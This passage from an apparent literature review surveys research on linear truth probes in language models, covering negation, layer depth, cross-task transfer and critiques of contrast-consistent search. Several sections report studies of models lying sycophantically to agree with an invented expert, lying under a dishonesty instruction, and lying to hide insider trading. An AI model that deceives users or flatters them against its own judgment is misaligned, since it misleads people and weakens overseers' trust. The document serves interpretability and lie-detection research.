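The claim about weaker models rests mainly on Bao, Zhang and colleagues' *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025). In eight Llama models, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements from each of Bürger and colleagues' six topics, then tested them on the negated versions. They counted transfer as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
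|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The order follows the models' general ability on standard benchmarks. Mistral-7B-v0.1, which falls between Llama-2-13B-Chat and Llama-3.1-8B in ability, also succeeded on four topics. In Llama-2-13B-Chat and the more capable models, the four kinds of probe performed almost equally well. Bao and colleagues therefore attribute the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found to the language model rather than the probing method.

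The trend is suggestive, but the test is lenient, since an AUROC just above 0.5 shows only that t_G is slightly longer than t_P, not that t_P has disappeared. Bao and colleagues also tested each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, near where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so the four successes out of six may reflect the choice of layer more than the model. Llama-2-7B may likewise combine negation at a later, untested layer.

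There is some evidence that weaker models reach a stable truth direction in later layers. Vicidomini found the flip in Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 14 of 28, whereas t_G was already ahead at the halfway point of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares truth directions for statements with and without added context, which is a different change from negation. The angle between them was smallest near layer 15 in the LLaMA and Mistral models, but only at layers 20 to 25 in the smaller Qwen and SmolLM models. In some cases the angle widened again in later layers, so a direction that is stable in the middle of a network may still change later.

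Model size also affected how models represented statements comparing numbers. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-7B, these statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In LLaMA-2-13B, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In LLaMA-2-70B, they separated along a common direction.

### Flips that persist late in base models

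Depth and size do not explain a recent result from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions fine-tuned on example dialogues. Laubrock trained probes two-thirds of the way through each network on simple statements about geography, then applied them to negated statements. The table shows the published scores converted to AUROC.

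| Model | Base | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.16 | 0.98 |

Both base models therefore still flip well past the depth at which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stops. Probes trained on the negated statements ranked them perfectly in both base models, so the activations did encode whether these statements were true, but not along the direction that worked for affirmative ones. Fine-tuning brought the two directions closer together. Poulis and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, which may be one reason they found such a clean transition.

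Laubrock also combined the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of the other. Replacing the first 8 of 32 layers of the fine-tuned models with base layers didn't harm their answers about negated statements, but replacing the first 16 removed the benefit of fine-tuning. So the change happens mostly in layers 9 to 16, again around the middle of the network.

These probes aren't directly comparable with those of Poulis and colleagues, because Laubrock asked the models whether each statement was true and read the activation after the cue "Answer:". The flip in the base models may therefore reflect how they prepare an answer. Both base models replied "False" to almost every statement.

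### "And", "or" and question answering

If capable models have a single truth direction, it should also work for other kinds of sentence. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative and negated statements together, then tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds of probe ranked the joined statements better than chance on every topic. They did better on "and" than on "or" for animals, chemical elements and Spanish words. Across models, scores again rose with general ability.

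The same probes transferred to question answering in Llama-3.1-8B. Bao and colleagues paired exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, with a right and a wrong answer. For trivia questions from TriviaQA, they used the model's own answers. The probes separated right from wrong answers better than chance on both datasets, and usually did better when the prompt included worked examples. On MMLU, they generally outperformed probes trained on MMLU itself. They also worked on questions about a passage in the prompt and on summaries of news articles.

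The practical benefit was modest. Llama-3.1-8B answered 55.3 percent of the trivia questions correctly. Keeping only the 80.3 percent of answers that a probe classified as true raised accuracy to 64.1 percent. The filter therefore kept about 93 percent of the correct answers but removed only about 35 percent of the wrong ones.

Bao and colleagues omitted TTPD, the detector from Bürger and colleagues, from their main comparison, partly because they expect the affirmative and general directions to converge as models improve. But *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that TTPD still has an advantage in Gemma-2-9B. On compound sentences and open-domain facts, TTPD was stable from layer 21 of 42 onwards, while logistic regression fluctuated more. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, accuracy on these sentences peaked at layer 16, two layers later than on simple templates,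 which fits the idea that harder sentences need more layers to process.

### What the view predicts for stronger models

If this view is right, probes trained on affirmative statements in models stronger than these should transfer to negated ones with an AUROC close to 1 in most layers, and t_P should dominate only in the first layers. Adding negated statements to the probes' training data should make little difference. Truth probes should also work on types of sentence where they fail in weaker models. Nobody has tested these predictions on the largest models. Bao and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, and Poulis and colleagues tested models with up to 9 billion.

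### Where the explanation stops working

The counting tasks of Poulis and colleagues are a harder test. Their two-city task uses statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". Their five-city task has the same form but lists five cities, and the stated number may be wrong. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, well past the layer where t_G overtakes t_P, a probe trained on the two-city task had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city task, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city task itself.

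So the activations contain a good deal of information about whether the five-city statements are true, but mostly along a different direction. Polarity can't explain this, because none of them is negated. The failure is also not a flip, since 0.57 is close to chance.

The two-city task may not require counting, because a model can check that both cities are in the named country. When Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list, probes trained and tested on the same task performed worse with three cities than with two, but adding a fourth or fifth city barely lowered their performance further. The researchers infer that the need to count causes the problem, although longer lists also make the statements longer.

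A probe trained on single arithmetic operations, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple, negated and "and" statements about cities at layer 25. This is strong evidence for a shared component, because sums and cities have little else in common. But the same probe did much worse on equations with two operations and worse still on those with three. Even a probe trained on two operations stayed below an AUROC of 0.65 on equations with three.

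A defender of the view could reply that the model hasn't finished computing whether the harder statements are true when it reaches the full stop, so the probe would fail for the same reason as an early-layer probe on negation. Truth does become readable later in the network for counting and arithmetic than for simple facts, which fits this reply. But if unfinished computation can explain any failure, the view is hard to refute. Testing it would require checking whether the model can answer the same questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. If it can, and the probe still fails, the model computes truth without representing it along t_G. Poulis and colleagues didn't examine the models' answers.

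Transfer to the harder factual tasks was also low in all four models tested, which ranged from 2 to 9 billion parameters. If transfer depends on capability, larger models should eventually do better.

### A verdict or readiness to output "true"

Even where t_G dominates, it could represent either whether the statement is true, regardless of what the model outputs next, or the model's readiness to output a word such as "true". Later layers increasingly prepare the next token, and a direction that prepares "true" after true statements would also separate true from false statements, whether affirmative or negated.

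Most of the layer-by-layer evidence comes from bare statements, which don't prompt the model to answer "true". This favours the view that the activations represent a verdict on the statement rather than a prediction of the word "true". Marks and Tegmark also found three separate groups of influential activations when they did ask for a judgement: at the name of the city, at the end of the statement, where truth probes usually read, and at the end of the prompt. The last group is the only one for which they report that converting the activations directly into words gave "true" and "TRUE".

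Laubrock's results on base models show that a probe can detect whether a statement is true even when the model is not ready to say so. In the Apertus base model, a probe at the position where the model produces its answer ranked every true negated statement above every false one, while the model's answers tended to rank the false ones higher. But this probe was trained only on negated statements, so its success is not evidence for t_G. After fine-tuning, the direction that separated true from false coincided with the direction that decided the answer, so a probe at that position could no longer distinguish the model's verdict on a statement from its readiness to give that answer.

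Laubrock then copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the base models. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations at the statement's tokens in layer 12 transferred 82 percent of the improvement on negated statements. The figure was still 75 percent when the statement came before the question, and the model could not yet have been preparing an answer. In Apertus, copying the statement's activations transferred at most 23 percent, and the improvement came mainly from the tokens after the statement. Fine-tuning thus seems to have changed how OLMo 2 judges the statement, but mostly how Apertus gets from the statement to an answer.

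In one case in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, truth and the symbol that an assigned role prescribed as the answer could be read separately from the final layer, with probe scores of 1.000 for truth and 0.975 for the symbol. But the model didn't always output the prescribed symbol, so this result separates truth from the instructed answer, not from the answer the model was about to give.

A more direct test would reverse the link between truth and output. Researchers could tell a model to answer "A" for true statements and "B" for false ones, fit t_G on affirmative and negated statements, and then swap the letters. The ranking of statements along t_G should stay the same if t_G represents a verdict, but reverse if it represents readiness to output a particular letter. Both conditions would need to include a question, because Poulis and colleagues found that asking for a judgement is enough to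 rotate the direction. The model would also have to follow both instructions reliably, since otherwise a failure to reverse would not be evidence for either interpretation.

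## The view that truth directions range from general to local

Neither negation nor depth seems to explain why truth probes fail to transfer between the counting tasks of Poulis and colleagues. One possible explanation is that a model has a separate truth direction for each kind of task. Another is that it has truth directions of every degree of generality, from those that work for all tasks to those that work for only one.

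### The case for separate directions

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had three models with up to 8 billion parameters answer questions from seven collections: three on general knowledge, one on reading comprehension, one on biology and two on arithmetic. Another language model marked the answers. For each collection, the researchers trained a logistic-regression probe to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activation at the end of the answer.

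The probes transferred well among the general-knowledge collections, but transfer to and from biology and arithmetic was mostly poor. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and the pairs with higher cosines tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.59). When the researchers limited each probe to a few of the activation's 3,584 entries, most pairs of probes shared less than 15 percent of those entries.

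A probe trained on six tasks did much worse on a seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. A weighted sum of six separate probes, one for each of the other tasks, also did worse than that probe, even with weights chosen to suit the seventh task. Azizian and colleagues conclude that models probably have many "geometries of truth" that can't be reconciled.

The transfer failures are solid evidence, but "orthogonal" overstates the geometry. A cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, much smaller than the nearly 90 degrees expected between random directions in so many dimensions. The small overlap between sparse probes is weak evidence, because many entries of an activation carry similar information, and which of them a sparse probe uses is somewhat arbitrary.

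A bigger problem is that the labels describe the model's own answers. If a model gets a question wrong without representing its answer as false, the probe can succeed only by detecting something else, such as uncertainty. The model may represent uncertainty about a name quite differently from uncertainty about a sum, even if it represents the truth of statements the same way in both cases.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using right and wrong answers from benchmarks. They computed difference-of-means directions for science questions, biology questions and questions about common misconceptions in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Most cosines between these directions were below 0.17, and the highest was 0.31.

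However, each direction came from only 50 questions, and sampling noise pushes cosines towards 0. The signal-to-noise ratio that Armstrong and colleagues give for science questions in Llama-3.2-1B implies that noise makes up at least 60 percent of the science direction's squared length. If the other directions are equally noisy, a true cosine of 0.4 would appear as about 0.15.

### Training on more datasets

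*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar failure and a partial remedy a year before Azizian and colleagues' paper. The researchers trained a logistic-regression probe for LLaMA2-7b-chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its accuracy was 82 percent on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54 percent on eight other datasets.

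They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which cover three other kinds. Average accuracy rose to 69 percent for logistic regression and 70 percent for the difference of means. In Mistral-7B, the difference of means reached 77 percent. The variety of datasets mattered more than their size, since 10 examples from each worked about as well as 800. These probes combined the outputs of selected attention heads from several layers, so the result doesn't show that a single direction in the residual stream would do as well.

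In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar improvement with probes that read a single layer. They compared probes trained only on TruthfulQA with probes trained on several datasets, excluding the test dataset. The table gives the average AUROC on three datasets, which cover science questions, commonsense questions and factual claims.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on several other datasets |
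|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |

The three GPT-2 models gained little. They were the smallest models tested and the only ones without instruction tuning, so it's unclear which difference matters.

These results conflict with those of Azizian and colleagues less than the papers' titles suggest. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on other tasks did worse than one trained on the target task. Liu and colleagues mainly compared such a probe with one trained on a single dataset, and found that it did better. Liu and colleagues' figures show both effects. Logistic regression was 54 percent accurate after training on TruthfulQA alone, 69 percent after training on many other tasks, and 79 percent once the training data also included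 the test datasets. Training on other tasks therefore closed about 60 percent of the 25-point gap, and adding the test datasets closed the rest.

### The spectrum hypothesis

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel, Kriegeskorte and Hase argue that both sides are partly right. They propose that the same activations contain some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that do so in several domains and some that do so in only one. A probe trained on one domain learns a mixture of these directions.

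In the notation used earlier, the direction for domain c becomes

d_c = g + r_c + s_c

where g is common to all domains, r_c is common to c and some others, and s_c is found in c alone. If a probe fails to transfer, the mixture that works in one domain doesn't work in the other, but g may still exist. Equally, if a probe transfers well, s_c may still exist, because the probe may simply not depend on it much. The authors think that earlier work made the first mistake when it treated failed transfer and low cosines as evidence against a general direction.

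The hypothesis is hard to refute because it allows almost any pattern of partial transfer. It would be false only if all domains shared a single direction and had no others, or if they shared none. Finding out which domains share directions is more informative, and the team built several datasets to do this.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The first datasets cover five types of truth.

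- Definitional truths hold by definition, such as "A triangle has three sides".
- Empirical truths are facts about the world, such as the boiling point of water at sea level.
- Logical truths follow by inference. For example, if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- Fictional truths hold within a story, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor".
- Ethical truths concern whether most people would consider an action wrong.

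For the first four types, Gemini 3 Pro wrote true claims and then turned them into false ones by adding a "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. This makes "not" a clue to falsehood, so some of the transfer among these four types may come from the wording. This objection applies less to the ethical examples, which come from an existing dataset and in which the model's reply is either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

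The other two datasets involve lying. For the sycophantic-lying set, the team asked the model multiple-choice questions in science, mathematics and medicine. They then repeated each question with a short biography of an invented expert, such as a physics professor at Stanford, who states a preferred answer. If the model switches from its first answer to the expert's, the team counts this as a lie. In the matching honest example, the same expert prefers the model's first answer and the model repeats it. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so the examples differ only in whether it has abandoned its first answer. Llama-3.3-70B switched 8.5 percent of the time.

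Calling this a lie assumes that the model doesn't accept the new answer. But an expert's opinion is evidence, and the model switched more often when it was less confident in its first answer, as a person open to persuasion would. If the expert sometimes persuaded the model, a good truth probe should score the new answer as true in those cases.

Some evidence suggests that models represent sycophantic and genuine agreement differently. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compared directions for the two, mainly in Qwen3-30B-Instruct. The cosine similarity between them was about 0.99 in early layers but below 0.2 in middle layers. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a persuaded model could still retain a trace of its original answer.

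The expectation-inverted set uses true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell's data, preceded by the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The instruction calls for false statements, so false statements count as honest and true ones as lies. The set is meant to distinguish probes that detect whether a statement is true from probes that detect whether it fits the user's expectations.

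### Transfer in Llama-3.3-70B

The team trained logistic-regression probes on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using the average activation over the model's reply. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional truths had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. These probes transferred to some existing tests in which a model lies to achieve a goal, such as hiding insider trading. But their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying.

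For expectation-inverted lying, the reversed labels make 0.55 more interesting than it looks. The table compares it with what two ideal probes would score.

| Probe | AUROC on ordinary statements | AUROC on the expectation-inverted set |
|---|---|---|
| Detects whether a statement is true | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Detects whether a statement fits the instruction | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Trained on the five truth types | High | About 0.55 |

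If the instruction had no effect on how the model represents truth, the trained probes should have ranked the true statements above the false ones, and so scored near 0 on the reversed labels. Instead, they ranked neither group consistently above the other. So the instruction, or something else about this dataset, stops the ordinary truth direction from separating true statements from false ones.

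In the other direction, a probe trained on the expectation-inverted set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five truth types. Part of this apparent reversal comes from the labels, because the probe was trained to give false statements high scores but tested on whether it gave true statements high scores. With factual truth as the label in both training and testing, the AUROC is about 0.72, which is moderate, ordinary transfer.

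Wording can also cause scores below 0.5. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested classifiers that use only the words of the statements in Marks and Tegmark's datasets. After training on "larger than" comparisons, such a classifier got every "smaller than" comparison wrong, probably because statements that begin with a large number tend to be true in the first set and false in the second. A probe that relied on such cues would make the model's truth direction appear to flip even if it had stayed the same.

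A single probe performed about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe, though it had been trained on examples from all of them. It can't simply be detecting factual truth, because it has to score true statements above false ones in the first five datasets and below them in the expectation-inverted set. The team takes the probe's success as evidence for domain-general directions. They also used erasure to look for directions at each level of generality. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern of transfer.

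### Why a weighted cosine predicts transfer

The team also asked whether the angle between two probes predicts how well one works on the other's data. The plain cosine did so only moderately, with an R² of 0.56, meaning that it accounted for 56 percent of the variation in AUROC. A weighted version had an R² of 0.98. For two probe directions a and b, it is

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Here Σ includes the difference between true and false statements as well as the variation within each class.

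If both probes score the same test statements, aᵀΣb is the covariance of the two sets of scores, so cos_Σ is the correlation between them. The plain cosine compares the probes' weights and treats all directions equally, including those in which the activations hardly vary.

For example, suppose the activations have three uncorrelated coordinates, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first and 1 in the other two. The probes a = (1, 3, 0) and b = (1, 0, 3) have a plain cosine of only 1/10. But their scores come mostly from the first coordinate, so their weighted cosine is 100/109, or about 0.92. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 coordinates, and the team estimates that its activations on these datasets effectively vary in fewer than 100 dimensions. A probe can therefore have large weights that hardly affect its scores but bring its plain cosine with other probes close to 0.

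Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the relationship is so close to a straight line. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the spread within each class. If the classes are balanced and the scores follow bell curves, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the reference probe, trained on the test domain, separates the classes very well, then

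cos_Σ ≈ s / √(4 + s²)

Both formulas describe S-shaped curves whose bends nearly cancel, so over most of the range AUROC is roughly 0.5 plus 0.56 times the weighted cosine. An AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to a weighted cosine of about 0.09, and an AUROC of 0.28 to about −0.4. Across three models and 24 datasets, including some on gender and sentiment, R² was at least 0.93 for the weighted cosine but fell as low as 0.06 for the plain cosine. The relationship is weaker for difference-of-means probes, with an R² of 0.79.

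The derivation also makes an R² of 0.98 less surprising. A reference probe that separates the test domain almost perfectly gives scores that nearly match the true labels, so correlating another probe's scores with the reference probe's scores is close to measuring the other probe's accuracy. The high R² therefore doesn't favour the spectrum hypothesis over separate directions. The calculation also needs labelled examples from the new domain, which could be used to test the probe directly.

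One of Cho and colleagues' tests weakens the argument that low cosines show truth directions to be separate. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47 on a dataset of invented answers, so some of them clearly ranked the answers in reverse. The plain cosine between the two datasets' directions had an absolute value of only 0.08, which would suggest scores near chance. Azizian and colleagues may likewise report low cosines where directions are shared, though the transfer failures they measured would remain.

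Because Σ comes from the test data, the weighted cosine can also change when the training and test domains swap. Transfer can therefore be near chance one way and clearly reversed the other way, as with the expectation-inverted set.

### Base models and chat models

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is a chat model, meaning it was trained further after learning to predict text. To see whether this post-training affects transfer, the team compared chat models with their base versions. They trained probes on four truth types, leaving out the ethical one, and tested the probes on sycophantic lying.

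| Model | AUROC in the base model | AUROC in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

A Llama model with 3 billion parameters changed in the same way. Two Qwen models did so only with much stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights in the probe, so the effect depends partly on how one trains the probe. Post-training doesn't always make truth directions more local. Laubrock found that fine-tuning brought the directions for affirmative and negated statements closer together.

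The team suggests that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, though it's disputed whether they are. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at different stages of training. Every base model already moved towards an answer stated in the prompt, and moved further when the answer came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable stranger.

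After post-training, a statement in the prompt changed fewer of the models' answers. However, post-training added a tendency to abandon an answer when the user objects in a later message. The prompts in the sycophantic-lying set state an opinion together with the question and include no later objection. Base models already change their answers in response to such opinions.

Model size further complicates the explanation. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examined 56 open models ranging from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Instruction tuning could make small models less robust to social pressure but usually made large ones more robust. Yet in the Llama models, transfer to sycophantic lying fell at every size tested. If weaker transfer caused sycophancy, the larger models should also have become less robust.

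Another possibility is that post-training strengthens the model's representation of the user's opinion. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the mechanism behind sycophantic agreement was already present in the base model. Post-training amplified the components that carry a stated opinion and left those that retrieve the answer almost unchanged. This could lengthen the part of the direction that is specific to sycophantic lying without shortening the general part. A probe trained on ordinary facts would then transfer less well, even though the model kept all of the truth signal that the domains share.

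## The view that the probes read something other than truth

The accounts so far assume that truth probes read truth, at least in part, which sceptics question. True statements also tend to be statements that most people believe, that appear in textbooks and that users expect from an assistant. A direction fitted to true and false statements could represent any of these properties instead, and it would then fail or flip on statements where that property doesn't match truth. On this view, a flip doesn't show that the model's representation of truth has changed, because the direction never represented truth.

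Success on negated statements doesn't refute this objection. "Paris is not in Spain" is true and nearly everyone believes it, so a direction for common belief would handle negation as well as t_G does. Bao and colleagues argue that capable models have a consistent truth direction, but they concede that their probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts, because models learn largely by imitating human text.

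### Levinstein and Herrmann's argument

Levinstein and Herrmann allow that models could have beliefs. Critics had argued that a system trained only to predict text can't track truth. They reply that an investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies, and a model may likewise predict text better if it tracks what is true. But they doubt the evidence from probes.

1. A model has something like a belief only if it internally distinguishes true sentences from false ones and uses the distinction to work out its output.
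2. Researchers fit probes either to labels of their own or to conditions of logical coherence.
3. On any set of sentences that researchers can label with confidence, other properties coincide with truth almost perfectly.
4. Properties other than truth can also satisfy the coherence conditions.
5. So a probe that matches the labels or satisfies the conditions may not have found anything like a belief.

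The first premise rests on three conditions that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the second condition with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone who reverses the tips gets accurate forecasts, but these aren't the uncle's beliefs, since he trades on his own predictions. A probe could likewise extract accurate true-or-false judgments from activations that the model uses in some other way.

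The third premise follows from how researchers choose their data. They need statements that are clearly true or false, which excludes contested ones, such as the claim that a higher minimum wage increases unemployment. For textbook facts, "true", "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by scientists" give nearly the same labels. Imperfect labels make these properties even harder to separate. Azaria and Mitchell's data include the statement that humans have five senses, which many people believe but isn't clearly true. If it is labeled "true", a probe for common belief has an advantage over a probe for truth on that item.

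A follow-up paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), sets out four requirements that a representation can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A direction that flips between contexts does badly on uniformity. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tests all four and reports strong accuracy and use in large models, moderate coherence, and directions that were consistent across domains when the training data were diverse. This supports the idea that models have something like beliefs, but a direction for "commonly believed" could produce similar results, because it would be accurate on ordinary facts in every domain and steering along it could well change the model's answers.

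### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS avoids the problem of labels by not using any. Burns and colleagues argue in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a model are likely to share. If they are right, searching for a feature with those properties should find truth.

The method turns each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into a pair of texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". To hide the ending from the probe, researchers normalise the two groups separately, subtracting each group's average activation and dividing by its standard deviation. They then train a linear probe, whose output p lies between 0 and 1, to minimise the sum over all pairs of

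[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, is 0 when the two outputs add up to 1. A probe could get this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises pairs in which neither output is near 0. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total loss of 0.25, outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 a loss of 0.16, and outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1, however confident the model is. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Researchers usually choose the end that gives an accuracy above 50 percent, so 50 percent is the worst possible score.

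In the original study, CCS was often more than 80 percent accurate, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. Its accuracy was 62 percent on GPT-J, the only model in the study that processes text strictly from left to right, as the Llama models do.

One can see what the consistency loss excludes by comparing some features on a sentence and its negation.

| Feature | "Paris is in France" | "Paris is not in France" | Low consistency loss? |
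|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most people believe it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alice, who thinks Paris is in Spain, believes it | No | Yes | Yes |
| It contains no "not" | Yes | No | Yes, unless normalisation hides it |
| The city and country match | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row is the feature that t_P seems to record, so with pairs of this kind the consistency loss rules out one direction that flips with negation. But it doesn't rule out common belief or a particular person's belief.

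Levinstein and Herrmann point out that coherent scores need not measure truth. For any sentence x and any property P, the probability that x is true and has P, plus the probability that x is false or lacks P, equals 1.

This objection to CCS is weaker than it looks, because CCS applies the same probe to a sentence and its negation. If a fact is obscure, neither the sentence stating it nor its negation is both true and commonly believed. A probe for that combined property would output 0 for both and incur a consistency loss of 1. To avoid this loss, it would have to read one property in affirmative sentences and a different one in negated sentences. The objection still holds for well-known facts, where a probe for the combined property would not incur this loss.

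Levinstein and Herrmann also tried CCS on LLaMA 30b, with affirmative sentences and their negations as pairs. Their probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer, reached losses between 0.003 and 0.013 but were only 50 to 57 percent accurate. At two of the three layers, the probes had learned to detect negation. Their outputs averaged at least 0.96 for affirmative sentences and less than 0.04 for negated ones, despite the normalisation. In the version published in *Philosophical Studies*, Levinstein and Herrmann restrict this finding to non-linear probes. Linear probes couldn't separate the two groups after normalisation, but they still found low-loss directions that were uncorrelated with truth.

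### Random words and Alice's opinions

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by answering according to any binary property of the questions, such as whether each has an even number of letters. Let h be the value of that property, 0 or 1, for a given question. Suppose the probe outputs h for the text ending in "Yes" and 1 − h for the text ending in "No", so that its answer to the question is h. The two outputs add up to 1, so the consistency loss is 0. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is 0 too.

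A second theorem covers probes whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Any probe can be changed to give any classification of the questions, with no change in the loss, by replacing each of its two outputs p with 1 − p on selected questions. The theorem uses a corrected confidence term that treats 0 and 1 alike.

The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training would find them. For example, a model probably has no direction for whether the number of letters is even. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and in two 11-billion-parameter versions of T5. They compared CCS with principal component analysis and with k-means, which sorts activations into clusters. None of the three methods uses labels during training.

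In the simplest experiment, each text contained a film review and a claim that its sentiment was positive or negative. The researchers then added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to each text. In Chinchilla, accuracy on the sentiment fell to 50 percent for all three methods. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the random word with 100 percent accuracy.

The random word is the same in both texts of a pair, but a consistent feature has to take opposite values in them, so the word alone is not such a feature. The likely explanation for the result is that the activation at the last word combines that word with the "positive" or "negative" before it. A probe can read this combination, just as t_P reflects a combination of truth and polarity.

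In a more realistic experiment, the prompt described Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review as positive or negative at random. The three methods then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but not the sentiment of the review. This took only one statement of her opinion in Chinchilla and the original T5, but several in the version of T5 trained to follow instructions.

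In another experiment, the prompt's examples showed Alice sorting texts by topic and deliberately mislabelling those about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt didn't state her opinion on the new text to be classified. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes in Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would give. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. Principal component analysis and k-means remained accurate, and so did the methods tested on the instruction-trained T5, so the effect depends on the method and the model.

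Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may not track a character's beliefs. When the prompt states Alice's opinion, a probe may detect only whether the text repeats one word, "positive" or "negative", or uses both.

But other evidence suggests that models store beliefs and facts in a similar form. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* examined three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using prompts in which a character's belief differs from reality. Researchers swapped activations between belief and reality within a subspace fitted to only one of them, which moved the model's answer 87 to 95 percent of the way to the swapped-in value. A separate mechanism seems to select which value the model reports. A probe that read only the shared subspace couldn't distinguish the character's belief from reality. However, these experiments concern values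 such as colours, not the truth of whole sentences.

CCS and principal component analysis also agreed more often than their accuracies would predict, although principal component analysis ignores consistency. This suggests that CCS mostly finds whichever feature is most prominent after normalisation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the same hidden assumption, that the most prominent feature left after normalisation is knowledge. Vicidomini's search without truth labels also found the strongest feature, which was t_P.

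These results refute the claim that consistency is enough to identify knowledge, but they are much weaker evidence against probes trained on labels. Logistic regression, which uses labels, worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, so the correct answer was still readable when the unsupervised methods missed it.

### Consistency when polarity is reversed

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) uses consistency to evaluate CCS probes after training. Its method, polarity-aware CCS, pairs a safe statement such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" with a harmful counterpart such as "Women are too emotional to lead". Adding "Yes" or "No" to each statement gives four probe outputs: a₊ and a₋ for the safe statement, b₊ and b₋ for the harmful one.

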